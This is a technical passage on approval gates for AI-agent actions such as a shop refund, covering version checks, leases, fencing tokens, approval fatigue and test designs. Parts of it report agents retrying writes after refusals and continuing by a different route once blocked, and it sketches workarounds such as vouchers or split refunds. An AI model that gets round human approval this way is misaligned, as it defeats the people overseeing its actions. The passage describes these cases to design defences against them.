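The percentages count attempted retries, not completed ones. The runtime still controlled the writes under every notice, and the notice affected only how often the models tried again. Even with the best notice, the models attempted about 29 retries after the 1,839 refusals. Larger models may do better, but a low average doesn't rule out a retry after the next refusal.

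The version check alone doesn't stop such an attempt. If the refund tool fetches the current tag for each call, a retry is a new write that requires version 12, so it succeeds. The runtime therefore has to close the approval when the write is refused, and the refund tool has to reject any call that lacks an open approval for that amount, order and version.

A blocked agent may also try another way to get the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. An agent that can't refund 80 GBP might issue a voucher for 80 GBP, or two refunds of 40 GBP each. If only the refund tool requires approval, neither the closed approval nor the version check prevents the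 voucher. The approval rule should cover every action that gives the customer money or something worth money.

### How often the approver has to look again

The earlier formula for false refusals covers all refusals if it counts every change to the order. With independent changes at an average rate *r*, and a time *T* between loading the order for the approver and sending the write, a version check refuses the write with probability 1 − e^(−rT). If the runtime asks again after every refusal and each round takes equally long, each round succeeds with probability e^(−rT). The average number of rounds until the first success is one divided by that probability:

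```
e^(rT)
```

The next table assumes one change every two hours (*r* = 0.5 per hour), twelve times the rate in the earlier refund calculations. This rate would suit a busy order with frequent delivery updates. The last two columns assume that one change in five affects a fact behind the refund, so the effective rate for a fact check is 0.1 per hour. All these rates are illustrative, not measured.

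| Time from loading to writing | Version check refuses | Average rounds | Fact check refuses | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.0% | 1.1 | 1.7% | 1.0 |
| 42 minutes | 29.5% | 1.4 | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| 4 hours | 86.5% | 7.4 | 33.0% | 1.5 |

The number of rounds grows exponentially with the review time. Making each review 24 times as long, from 10 minutes to 4 hours, raises the average total wait from about 11 minutes to almost 30 hours. Some waits would be much longer than the average, and 48% of requests with a 4-hour review would still be unfinished after five rounds.

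A change that matters often ends the request instead of starting another round of review. If the runtime abandons a refund after any such change and each review takes 4 hours, the approver reviews each refund 2.2 times on average with a version check. Only 29% of refunds go through, compared with 67% with a fact check, because each false refusal starts another 4-hour wait during which a change that matters can happen.

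Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases and counted the extra human work caused by rechecking an approval whenever something it depended on changed. Their design sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for a design that never rechecked. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant changes, checking the whole case made the software repeat 74 decisions, while checking only the relevant facts caused no repeats. The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and two of the four have addresses at a company called RunCtrl, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it in a real business.

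#### Approval fatigue

People may pay less attention as requests pile up, but the formula treats each round as an equally careful review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the least and most experienced tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

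Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Their reviewers also saw different code each time. An approver who gets seven requests about one refund might become more irritated than those reviewers, or more suspicious. The study is therefore a warning about frequent reviewing in general, but it didn't measure how people respond to repeated requests about the same action.

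The median time from submission to review in that study rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably in part because of longer queues. At one change every two hours, a 3.9-hour wait would mean about 7 rounds and a 13.5-hour wait more than 800. Few approvals would face such extreme conditions, but refusals can realistically compound. Each refusal adds a request to the queue, and the longer queue delays every approval, which causes more refusals.

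People respond to too many prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had enabled automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31 reports, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files.

People can be inattentive even without a long series of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw permission prompts for 238 actions that went beyond the task and approved 96 of them (40.3%). Protection therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

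The runtime also should not loosen its permissions in response to repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that these may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. A system that adapts its permissions might wrongly treat seven approvals of the same refund as a reason to skip the eighth.

A fact check reduces the number of approval requests and limits them to those that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each request, and found that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones matter. Its ranking of policies depended on how much fatigue the simulation assumed, so the result supports the principle but not a particular number of requests.

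### When the order keeps changing

A request can repeat this loop indefinitely if somebody always changes the order first, a problem called *starvation*. In a related problem, *livelock*, two agents keep working but each one's change invalidates the other's. The runtime should limit the rounds, for example to two, and then change its approach instead of asking the same way a third time.

The easiest remedy is to shorten the time between loading the order and writing to it. If a request waits in a queue for four hours but the approver needs five minutes to read it, the runtime can reload the order and recheck the proposal when the approver opens the request. If the order changes once every two hours on average, this cuts the chance of a refusal from 86.5% to 4.1%.

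Sending the second request to whoever is free also helps. Suppose half the approvers take 10 minutes and the other half take 4 hours. The average is 4.2 rounds of approval if every request goes back to the same person, but 1.9 if each round goes to a randomly chosen approver. A different approver will know less about the case, which is another reason to include the history in the request.

An expiry time on approvals doesn't replace a version check. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* notes that a short limit cuts off careful reviews, while a long one lets fast changes through. In the refund case, the other worker's change came one minute after the approval, so without a version check, even a five-minute limit would have let the second payment through.

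Another remedy is to make the target smaller. If delivery updates cause most of the changes, the shop can store them in a separate record so they no longer raise the order's version. This is safe only if the updates it moves can't affect the refund. An update showing that the parcel never arrived would be relevant, so the shop might move only updates about the parcel's intermediate stops.

### Leases and fencing tokens

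If the order still changes too often, the runtime can take a short *lease* on it. A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed runtime or an absent approver can't block the order forever. Similarly, when STORM rejects an agent's edit, it briefly reserves the file for that agent, which stops two agents from endlessly invalidating each other's work.

The lease should start when the approver opens the second request, not when the request enters the queue. Here is how the order database could grant one for five minutes:

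```
UPDATE orders
SET    lease_token = lease_token + 1,
       lease_until = now() + interval '5 minutes'
WHERE  id = 4711
  AND (lease_until IS NULL OR lease_until < now())
RETURNING lease_token, version;
```

If the statement changes a row, the runtime holds the lease and reads the order to show the approver. Every other program that writes to the order has to include the same condition on `lease_until`, and wait or give up if another program holds the lease.

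The expiry time brings back the problem of the stalled gateway, whose write can arrive after the lock has passed to another program. Suppose a busy order has reached version 14:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The approver opens the request, and the runtime gets a lease with token 33 |
| 11:05 | The lease expires while the approver is on the phone |
| 11:06 | Another worker gets a lease with token 34 and begins to process a return |
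| 11:07 | The approver allows the refund, and the agent's write arrives with token 33 |

The order is still at version 14 at 11:07, because the other worker hasn't changed it yet, so a version check alone would let the refund through in the middle of the other worker's lease. The number in `lease_token` prevents this. It is a *fencing token*, a number that rises with every new lease, and the target refuses writes that carry an old one:

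```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = true, refund_gbp = 80,
       version = version + 1, lease_until = NULL
WHERE  id = 4711 AND version = 14 AND lease_token = 33;
```

Since the order's token is now 34, the statement changes no rows. If nobody had taken a new lease after 11:05, the token would still be 33 and the write would succeed, which would be safe because the order wouldn't have changed. The write also has to meet the condition on the refund limit, since a lease on the order doesn't stop a manager from lowering that limit.

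The version check has to stay because a program that ignores leases can still change the order. It is also necessary if a separate lock service hands out the tokens and the target only stores the highest one it has received. Such a target would accept token 33 until the other worker's first write arrives with token 34.

With a lease, other people wait instead of the approver. If someone tries to change the target every two hours on average, a five-minute lease makes someone wait in about 4% of cases, for an average of two and a half minutes. A four-hour lease makes someone wait in 86.5% of cases, for an average of two hours. Without the lease, a four-hour review would lead to a refusal in the same share of cases. A two-hour wait may be too long for a customer who wants to correct an address before the parcel leaves.

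A lease can also block information the approver needs. When Zheng and colleagues locked the record before checking it, safe completions rose from 74.4% to 89.8% of trials, largely because the competing change had to wait until after the agent's write. Their lock typically lasted less than a millisecond. During a five-minute lease, a colleague may discover that the item isn't defective but be unable to record this until after the refund. Some writers, such as those who report fraud or correct the defect flag, should therefore be able to break a lease. Breaking it must raise the lease token so that the agent's pending write fails.

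### Letting the agents repair their own conflicts

The June 2026 paper *CoAgent* describes software that responds to a conflict between agents by reporting to an agent which value has changed. The agent's model then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected writes. The paper rejects locks because an agent may hold them for minutes while its model computes, and it rejects the usual abort-and-retry because one conflict can waste all of an agent's work.

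The framework works as follows:

1. It gives the agents a fixed order at the start, and the final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order.
2. The agents run at the same time, and their writes take effect immediately.
3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the framework notifies the later agent.
4. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the framework undoes and reapplies them, using a reversal that each tool prepared in advance.

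Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, which prevents two agents from correcting each other forever.

In one test, an agent repaired a faulty software image on a computer cluster while a second agent created a trial copy of one of the affected services. The second agent had read the image before the repair, so its copy was faulty too. Once notified, the second agent changed only the image and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other and 63.7 seconds under optimistic concurrency control, which made the second agent start again.

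Across ten deliberately conflicting workloads with ten trials each, the framework was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Optimistic concurrency control was slightly slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. But in 5 of the 100 trials with repair, a model received the notification and misjudged its relevance. The guarantee of a correct result depends on these judgements, and the ordering rules don't catch wrong ones. The tests used one inexpensive model, and the researchers expect stronger ones to do better.

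The protocol has no human approver. If a person had approved the trial copy before the image changed, the repaired copy would contain an image they had never seen, so an approval for that exact write would no longer apply. A broader approval, such as "make a copy that matches the live service", would cover the repair, but the model would then be deciding whether its own new write fits what the person meant.

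A prepared script can't reverse a payment, so the framework holds refunds and other irreversible actions back until every earlier agent has finished. This protects the refund from conflicts with those agents, but the framework orders only the tool calls that pass through it. The refund still needs its conditional write in case a support worker changes the order through the shop's website.

Model repair is most useful before the approver decides. If the defect flag changes while a request is queued, a notification lets the agent withdraw or revise its proposal, so the approver doesn't have to read the outdated one. After the decision, the runtime can still let the agent withdraw the refund, but any other repair needs a new approval.

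## Testing the check and verifying the result

A runtime without the version check works normally as long as nobody changes the order between the time the approver sees it and the time the runtime writes the refund. If the order changes once a day and approvals take 42 minutes, the order stays unchanged for about 97 refunds in 100, so the mistake can go unnoticed for weeks in ordinary use. A test therefore has to change the order at a chosen moment and then check how much money the customer received.

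### A stale approval in a live runtime

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* provides the most direct evidence on approvals. It tested DSH, an agent runtime that DeepSeek publishes as a research prototype. In the test, one session reads a protected file and queues a write for approval. A second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version of the file. The runtime then releases the first session's write.

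The researchers tried this eight times, with two families of language models and four ways of handling the first approval. Three runs failed during setup. Only one of the other five released a write whose file had changed since approval, and that write replaced the newer content.

A single run shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers therefore compared two dispatchers under controlled conditions, one that ignored the file's revision and one that compared it with the approved revision:

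| Test | Revision ignored | Revision compared |
|---|---|---|
| 160 constructed cases, file changed after approval | All 160 overwrote newer content | All 160 refused |
| 40 constructed cases, file unchanged | All 40 applied | All 40 applied |
| 100 constructed cases, write approved again after the change | All 100 applied | All 100 applied |
| 7 replays of recorded runs, with a competing write added | All 7 overwrote newer content | All 7 refused |
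| 4,000 simulated episodes | 1,502 overwrote newer content | None overwrote newer content |

Both dispatchers applied all seven replayed writes when the writes kept their original timing. The simulation had 1,000 episodes for each of four patterns, in which the competing write arrived immediately, later, in a race with the approved write, or out of order. The 1,502 overwrites were all 1,000 episodes with a later arrival and the 502 races that the competing write won.

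The dispatcher refused all 160 constructed conflicts, but this mainly confirms that it follows its design, because a program that compares two revision numbers was almost bound to refuse them. The 140 valid writes matter just as much, because a dispatcher that refused everything would also have blocked all 160 conflicts. The simulation produced no false refusals, but it had no test category for harmless changes, such as a corrected name on an order. The researchers also stress that the simulated episodes don't show how common the problem is, and that the comparison still has to be part of an indivisible write.

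DSH did handle withdrawn approvals properly, but a runtime like this can pass every withdrawal test and still fail every test in which someone changes the target.

An expiry time can't replace the version check, because it depends only on the approval's age. If the approver allows the refund at 10:40 and the write arrives at 10:42, any time limit gives the same result whether or not the other worker refunded the order at 10:41. An expiry time is still useful alongside the version check, because it stops a forgotten approval from taking effect a month later.

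### Five tests for the refund

The DSH cases suggest a small test set for any approved action. At the start of each test, order 4711 is at version 11 and has not been refunded, the refund limit is 100 GBP, and the agent has approval for an 80 GBP refund.

| Test | What happens | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged target | Nobody changes the order | Write accepted; order at version 12 |
| Changed before execution | The other worker refunds the order before the runtime starts to execute the approval | Write refused; order at version 12 |
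| Changed between check and write | The other worker refunds the order after the runtime's last read but before its write | Write refused; order at version 12 |
| Renewed approval | Someone corrects the customer's name, and after the first write fails, the approver allows the refund again at version 12 | First write refused, second accepted; order at version 13 |
| Two agents, one version | Two agents hold approved refunds for version 11 and send them together | One write accepted, one refused; order at version 12 |

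The customer should have been refunded exactly 80 GBP after every test. The test should read this total from the payment records, because the order is marked "refunded" whether one payment was made or two. It should also look for the approval identifier, `apr-9031`, to see whose refund went through. In the second and third tests, it should be the other worker's refund.

The third test needs a way to pause the runtime at the right moment. One option is a hook in the tool wrapper that runs just before the write:

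```
def test_changed_between_check_and_write():
    order = new_order(version=11, refunded=False)
    approval = approve_refund(order, 80)

    runtime.before_write = lambda: other_worker_refunds(order)
    result = runtime.execute(approval)

    assert result == "refused"
    assert current_version(order) == 12
    assert total_paid(order) == 80
    assert not operation_exists(approval.id)
```

In the two-agent test, the hook should hold each agent until both have finished their last reads, because waiting for a chance collision would take far too many runs.

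Different mistakes fail different tests:

| Runtime | Unchanged | Changed before | Changed between | Renewed | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the version the approver saw | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sends no condition | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Compares the order itself, then writes without a condition | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Fetches a fresh token just before the write | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
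| Refuses everything | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Testing only races would miss the fresh-token error, because a fresh token does protect the last few milliseconds before the write, and testing only earlier changes would miss check-then-write. A team can also check the tests themselves by running the whole set once with the condition removed. If the second test still passes, it is faulty.

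The refund also depends on the limit, which is in another record, so the second and third tests should run again with a manager lowering the limit instead of a worker refunding the order. If the new limit is 50 GBP, the write should fail, the order should stay at version 11, and the customer should receive no payment. The write should succeed if the new limit is 90 GBP.

The results need separate counts for wrong writes and false refusals, as a test by Lyu and colleagues illustrates. Across ten combinations of task and change, a runtime with no check gave the exact expected outcome in 40% of cases, compared with 20% for one that replanned after every version change. The unchecked runtime scored higher because it always kept the action as it was, which was correct for two of the five kinds of change, while replanning was correct for only one. The score treated releasing an action that should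 have stopped like any other error.

### A test for each of ATR's assumptions

All five tests can pass even if some program changes orders without raising the version, or the list of conditions omits something important. Lyu and colleagues give five assumptions under which they claim ATR, their runtime that rechecks the conditions behind an action, is safe. If the assumptions hold, no action can go through ATR while a condition is false, provided that the condition's failure should block the action and the target compares its version tokens during the write.

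The argument has two parts. If a condition is already false when ATR checks, complete dependencies lead ATR to the condition, and a sound check returns BLOCK. If it becomes false afterwards, its token changes. The target then finds that the token ATR sent no longer matches and refuses the write. Each assumption needs its own test:

| Assumption | Test for the refund | Result that reveals a failure |
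|---|---|---|
| Dependencies are complete | Withdraw the agent's authority to issue refunds, but leave the order and limit alone | The refund goes through |
| Checks are sound | Set the limit to 79.99, 80.00 and 80.01 GBP, then remove it | A refund at 79.99 GBP or with no limit, or a refusal at 80.00 or 80.01 GBP |
| Tokens always change | Change the order with every program that can write to it | A change leaves the token as it was |
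| The runtime sends the right token | After the approval, change the order and let the agent read it again for another task | The outgoing request contains version 12 |
| Enforcement is indivisible | Send two writes for version 11 directly to the order system at the same moment | Both succeed |

The first assumption is the hardest to test, because developers who forgot a condition are likely to forget the test for it too. Someone else, ideally a support worker who handles complaints, should list the changes that ought to stop a refund. Developers can then make each change in turn and see which refunds still go through. They can also remove one recorded link and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, no test covers that link.

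The test should also make each check unavailable, for instance by disconnecting the service that holds the refund limit. Lyu and colleagues ran three such tests, and ATR returned BLOCK each time. It is also useful to include a second team with a limit of 500 GBP. If the support team's refund goes through despite its own limit of 50 GBP, the check is probably reading the wrong record.

The token test has to cover changes made by import scripts, administrators' tools and the other worker's software, as well as those made by the agent. Making two changes within the same second would show whether a timestamp is too coarse to tell them apart, and restoring a backup would show whether a counter returns to an old number.

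The fourth test should inspect the request itself, since a write with a fresh token succeeds and looks normal in the log. For the fifth test, a few simultaneous requests aren't enough, because the server may process them one after the other. If developers control the order system, they can pause it between its comparison and its update while a second request arrives. Otherwise, they have to repeat the race many times, and even then a clean result is weaker evidence.

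### Version checks in deployed software

Mistakes in the last of these assumptions are common in real programs. *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied eight popular open-source applications, including three online shops, and found 91 places where developers had written their own protection against simultaneous changes instead of relying on database transactions. Of these, 65 used locks and 26 used checks before the write, such as version checks.

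They found 69 errors in 53 of the 91 cases. In 28 cases, the consequences were severe, such as overcharging customers or selling more stock than the shop had. The researchers reproduced every error and sent the developers 20 reports covering 46 cases. The developers acknowledged seven of those reports, covering 33 of the cases.

Of the 26 checks, 11 weren't done in one indivisible step with the write. All 11 were among the 16 that developers had written by hand. The other 10 used a database library that checks the version in the update's WHERE clause and increments it in the same statement, and none had this error.

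One of the faulty checks was in Discourse, a program for running online forums. Its developers put the version check and the change that followed inside one transaction block. But they sent the check through a second database library that the block didn't cover, so the database didn't treat the check and the change as a unit. The code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know how the two libraries interact. In an order system, the same mistake could raise the version to 12 before the refund details are saved. A runtime that read the order between those two steps would get the old details with the new version number.

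Ten of the 91 cases spanned several web requests, which makes them the most similar to an approval. When someone edits a Discourse post, for example, the first request fetches the text and the second saves the edit, perhaps many minutes later. Before saving, Discourse checks whether the post's text has changed. If it instead checked a version number that also increased with every page view, it would refuse edits even when the text hadn't changed. In another case, Discourse locked a post only after reading it, so one person's edit could still overwrite another's.

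Sixteen of the errors came from protecting too little. In Spree, an online shop, the code that returned web pages was protected, but the functions that did the same work and returned JSON were not. An agent issuing refunds would probably use the JSON functions, so a test that went through the shop's web pages would pass without testing the code the agent uses.

Three cases went wrong after a crash. In one, a crash during checkout in Spree could leave a payment marked "processing" permanently. The shop wouldn't start another payment or resume the old one, so the customer could never finish the purchase. An order stuck at "pending" after a refund would cause a similar problem. A test can check for this by stopping the runtime before and after it calls the payment provider.

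These figures aren't an error rate for web software in general. Tang and colleagues chose popular applications and searched their code and issue lists for words such as "lock" and "concurrency", which may have led them to places where developers already had problems. The study also predates today's agents. But the programs were widely used, some had hundreds of contributors, and the faulty code was often in central functions such as checkout. Where possible, developers should use a version check generated by a well-tested library. They should test any handwritten one by forcing a change between the check and the write.

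### When an approved write has an unapproved effect

A refund can start from the state the approver saw and still cause a change nobody approved. Databases can run a *trigger*, which is code that starts automatically when a record changes. Suppose a trigger on the order table adds a notification whenever someone issues a refund. The order is still at version 11, so the write passes its check and the order system reports success. But the database now contains a notification the approver didn't see, and another program may send it to the customer.

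*Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, a prototype that compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent. For the refund on a PostgreSQL database, it would work as follows:

1. The shop's software lists the changes that the approval covers. The agent can't write this list, because it could then approve its own mistakes.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval still matches the current state and marks it as used.
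3. It checks every route by which the write could leave a lasting change, including triggers and network connections. It has to be able to observe or block each one, and otherwise it doesn't run the write.
4. It runs the write in a transaction but doesn't commit. It also makes the database run any triggers that would normally wait until the commit.
5. It collects all the changes and compares them with the approved list.
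6. If the two match, it checks once more that nothing relevant has changed and commits. Otherwise it cancels the whole transaction.

With the trigger, the comparison would look like this:

```
approved    order 4711    refunded:  no -> yes
                          refund:    none -> 80 GBP
                          version:   11 -> 12

observed    order 4711    refunded:  no -> yes
                          refund:    none -> 80 GBP
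                          version:   11 -> 12
            notification  one new row

result      DIVERGED: cancel both changes
```

EffectMatch has two other results. EXACT means that the lists match and the observation was complete. INDETERMINATE means that EffectMatch can't establish whether it observed every change. EffectMatch saves the decision so that a program that starts later doesn't treat a rejected refund as complete.

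One of EffectMatch's settings compares only the tables affected, the type of operation and the number of writes. This setting would detect the notification, but not a refund of 800 GBP instead of 80 GBP. Checking a refund requires the setting that also compares values.

#### How well the comparison worked

In three public database tasks, the researchers added triggers that caused an extra write, a missing row or a wrong value. They ran each combination of task and fault three times, for 27 faulty runs. Running the SQL directly committed all 27 wrong results. A rule checker that inspected the SQL command also committed all 27, because the command was unchanged. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and committed all nine correct runs. When the researchers switched off only the comparison, EffectMatch committed all 27 wrong results.

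They also tested EffectMatch on twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, where it rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 correct ones. They worked out the approved changes for these tasks and the database tasks separately, using the request, the initial data and the business rules.

A larger test covered 206 tasks, with three runs of each per condition. One comparison system cancelled the work whenever a tool reported an error:

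| Outcome, out of 618 runs | No check | Cancel after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result saved when nothing went wrong | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result saved after an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after a duplicated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The system that relied on error messages saved wrong results when no tool reported a problem, and discarded 21 correct results where the agent had recovered from an error.

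EffectMatch scored perfectly here, but the approved changes came from saved results of correct runs. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can compare an outcome with a correct answer, but not that a shop can write that answer in advance for every refund. If the notification is a normal part of refunds and the shop leaves it off the list of approved changes, EffectMatch will reject every refund.

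Checking the proposal more carefully before execution wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers made 38 pairs of tasks, with a hidden extra effect in one task of each pair, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, the information available before execution. That information was identical for both tasks in a pair, so any decision applied to both. The model approved eight pairs, which let through eight hidden effects, and withheld approval for the other 30, which also stopped 30 harmless tasks. Inspecting the changes after execution but before the commit distinguished the two tasks in all 38 pairs.

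The researchers also connected EffectMatch to three live agent set-ups and gave each six tasks. It saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The three failures came from the way one set-up finished its work, and all three runs succeeded after a fix. These runs had no deliberately added faults, so they tested whether EffectMatch interferes with ordinary work.

The comparison added about 1 millisecond to typical tasks in a local simulator. On PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes for changes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks the tables involved until it commits or cancels, so other writers may have to wait.

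The main limit for refunds is that EffectMatch can't cancel a payment an outside provider has already made. It can control the request, compare the result afterwards, and stop any further steps if something is wrong. A shop that pays through a provider can use the full comparison when it claims the order, but not for the payment.

Developers can run a simpler version without EffectMatch. In a test environment, they can copy the relevant tables, run a refund, and list every difference. Any change that the approval screen doesn't mention should either be added to the screen or be removed from the refund. They should repeat the test whenever someone adds a trigger, because a trigger can change the outcome even if the agent and runtime stay the same.

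### What to log in operation

Tests cover the situations that someone thought of, and the software around the refund keeps changing. The runtime should therefore log each attempt in enough detail to reveal a check that has stopped working:

```
approval        apr-9031
target          /orders/4711
version shown   11
version sent    11
result          refused, condition failed
version found   12
changed         refunded: no -> yes
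next step       abandoned
```

The version sent with each refund should match the version shown to the approver, because the shop requires the exact version that the approver saw. A mismatch points to the fresh-token error or a mix-up between approvals. Four other measures are worth tracking over time.

The **refusal rate** is the share of approved writes that the target refuses because a condition failed. It should exclude login errors and lost replies, which have other causes. Separate rates for each type of record and length of wait are more useful than one average. An unusually low rate deserves as much attention as a high one. At the earlier estimate of 2.9%, which assumes one change a day, the chance of no refusals in 100 writes is about 5%, so seeing none could be luck. In 300 writes the chance is about 1 in 6,000, so seeing none probably means that the check has stopped working or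 that orders change less often than assumed.

The target can't identify false refusals, because it checks only whether the condition holds. The runtime can estimate how many there are by rechecking the facts behind the refund after each refusal. If the order is still delivered, defective and unrefunded, and the limit is high enough, the refusal may have been false. This test misses any fact that isn't on its list, so someone who knows the work should also review a sample of refusals. The log should record false refusals both as a share of refusals and as a share of all attempted writes. If 29 of 1,000 writes are refused and 25 of those refusals are false, the shares are 86% and 2.5%. The first suggests that the condition is broader than it needs to be, and the second measures how often it blocks a write unnecessarily.

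**Renewed approvals.** The log should record how often the runtime requests approval again, how long the second decision takes, and what the approver decides. If approvers allow nearly every second request within seconds, most of the changes may be harmless, or approvers may have stopped reading the requests. The sample of reviewed refusals can help distinguish the two.

The extra requests also have to be weighed against the mistakes that rechecking prevents, so a log needs to count both. In the 42 scripted cases from Bhadane and colleagues, rechecking approvals sent nine more actions to a person. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final state of the case, rechecking reduced the number that did from 15 to one. That one was still valid when the software sent it, but the case changed before the outside system had finished, so somebody had to reverse the effect.

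The number of **writes without a condition** should be zero for approved refunds. The order system should count them, because a tool wrapper that drops the token may also leave it out of the runtime's log. The count should include writes sent with `If-Match: *` and identify the program that sent each write. If the order system can refuse unconditional writes, the refusals will show which programs still need repair.

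A server that has started to ignore If-Match won't show up in this count, since the requests still contain the header. The runtime can detect this by repeating the outdated-tag probe on a test order every night. If the server accepts the probe request, the runtime should stop sending approved refunds until someone has found the cause.

To find the wrong refunds that went through, the shop has to compare the payment provider's records with its own approvals, because none of these measures counts them directly. It has to look for orders refunded twice, refunds with no approval, and amounts that differ from what the approver allowed.
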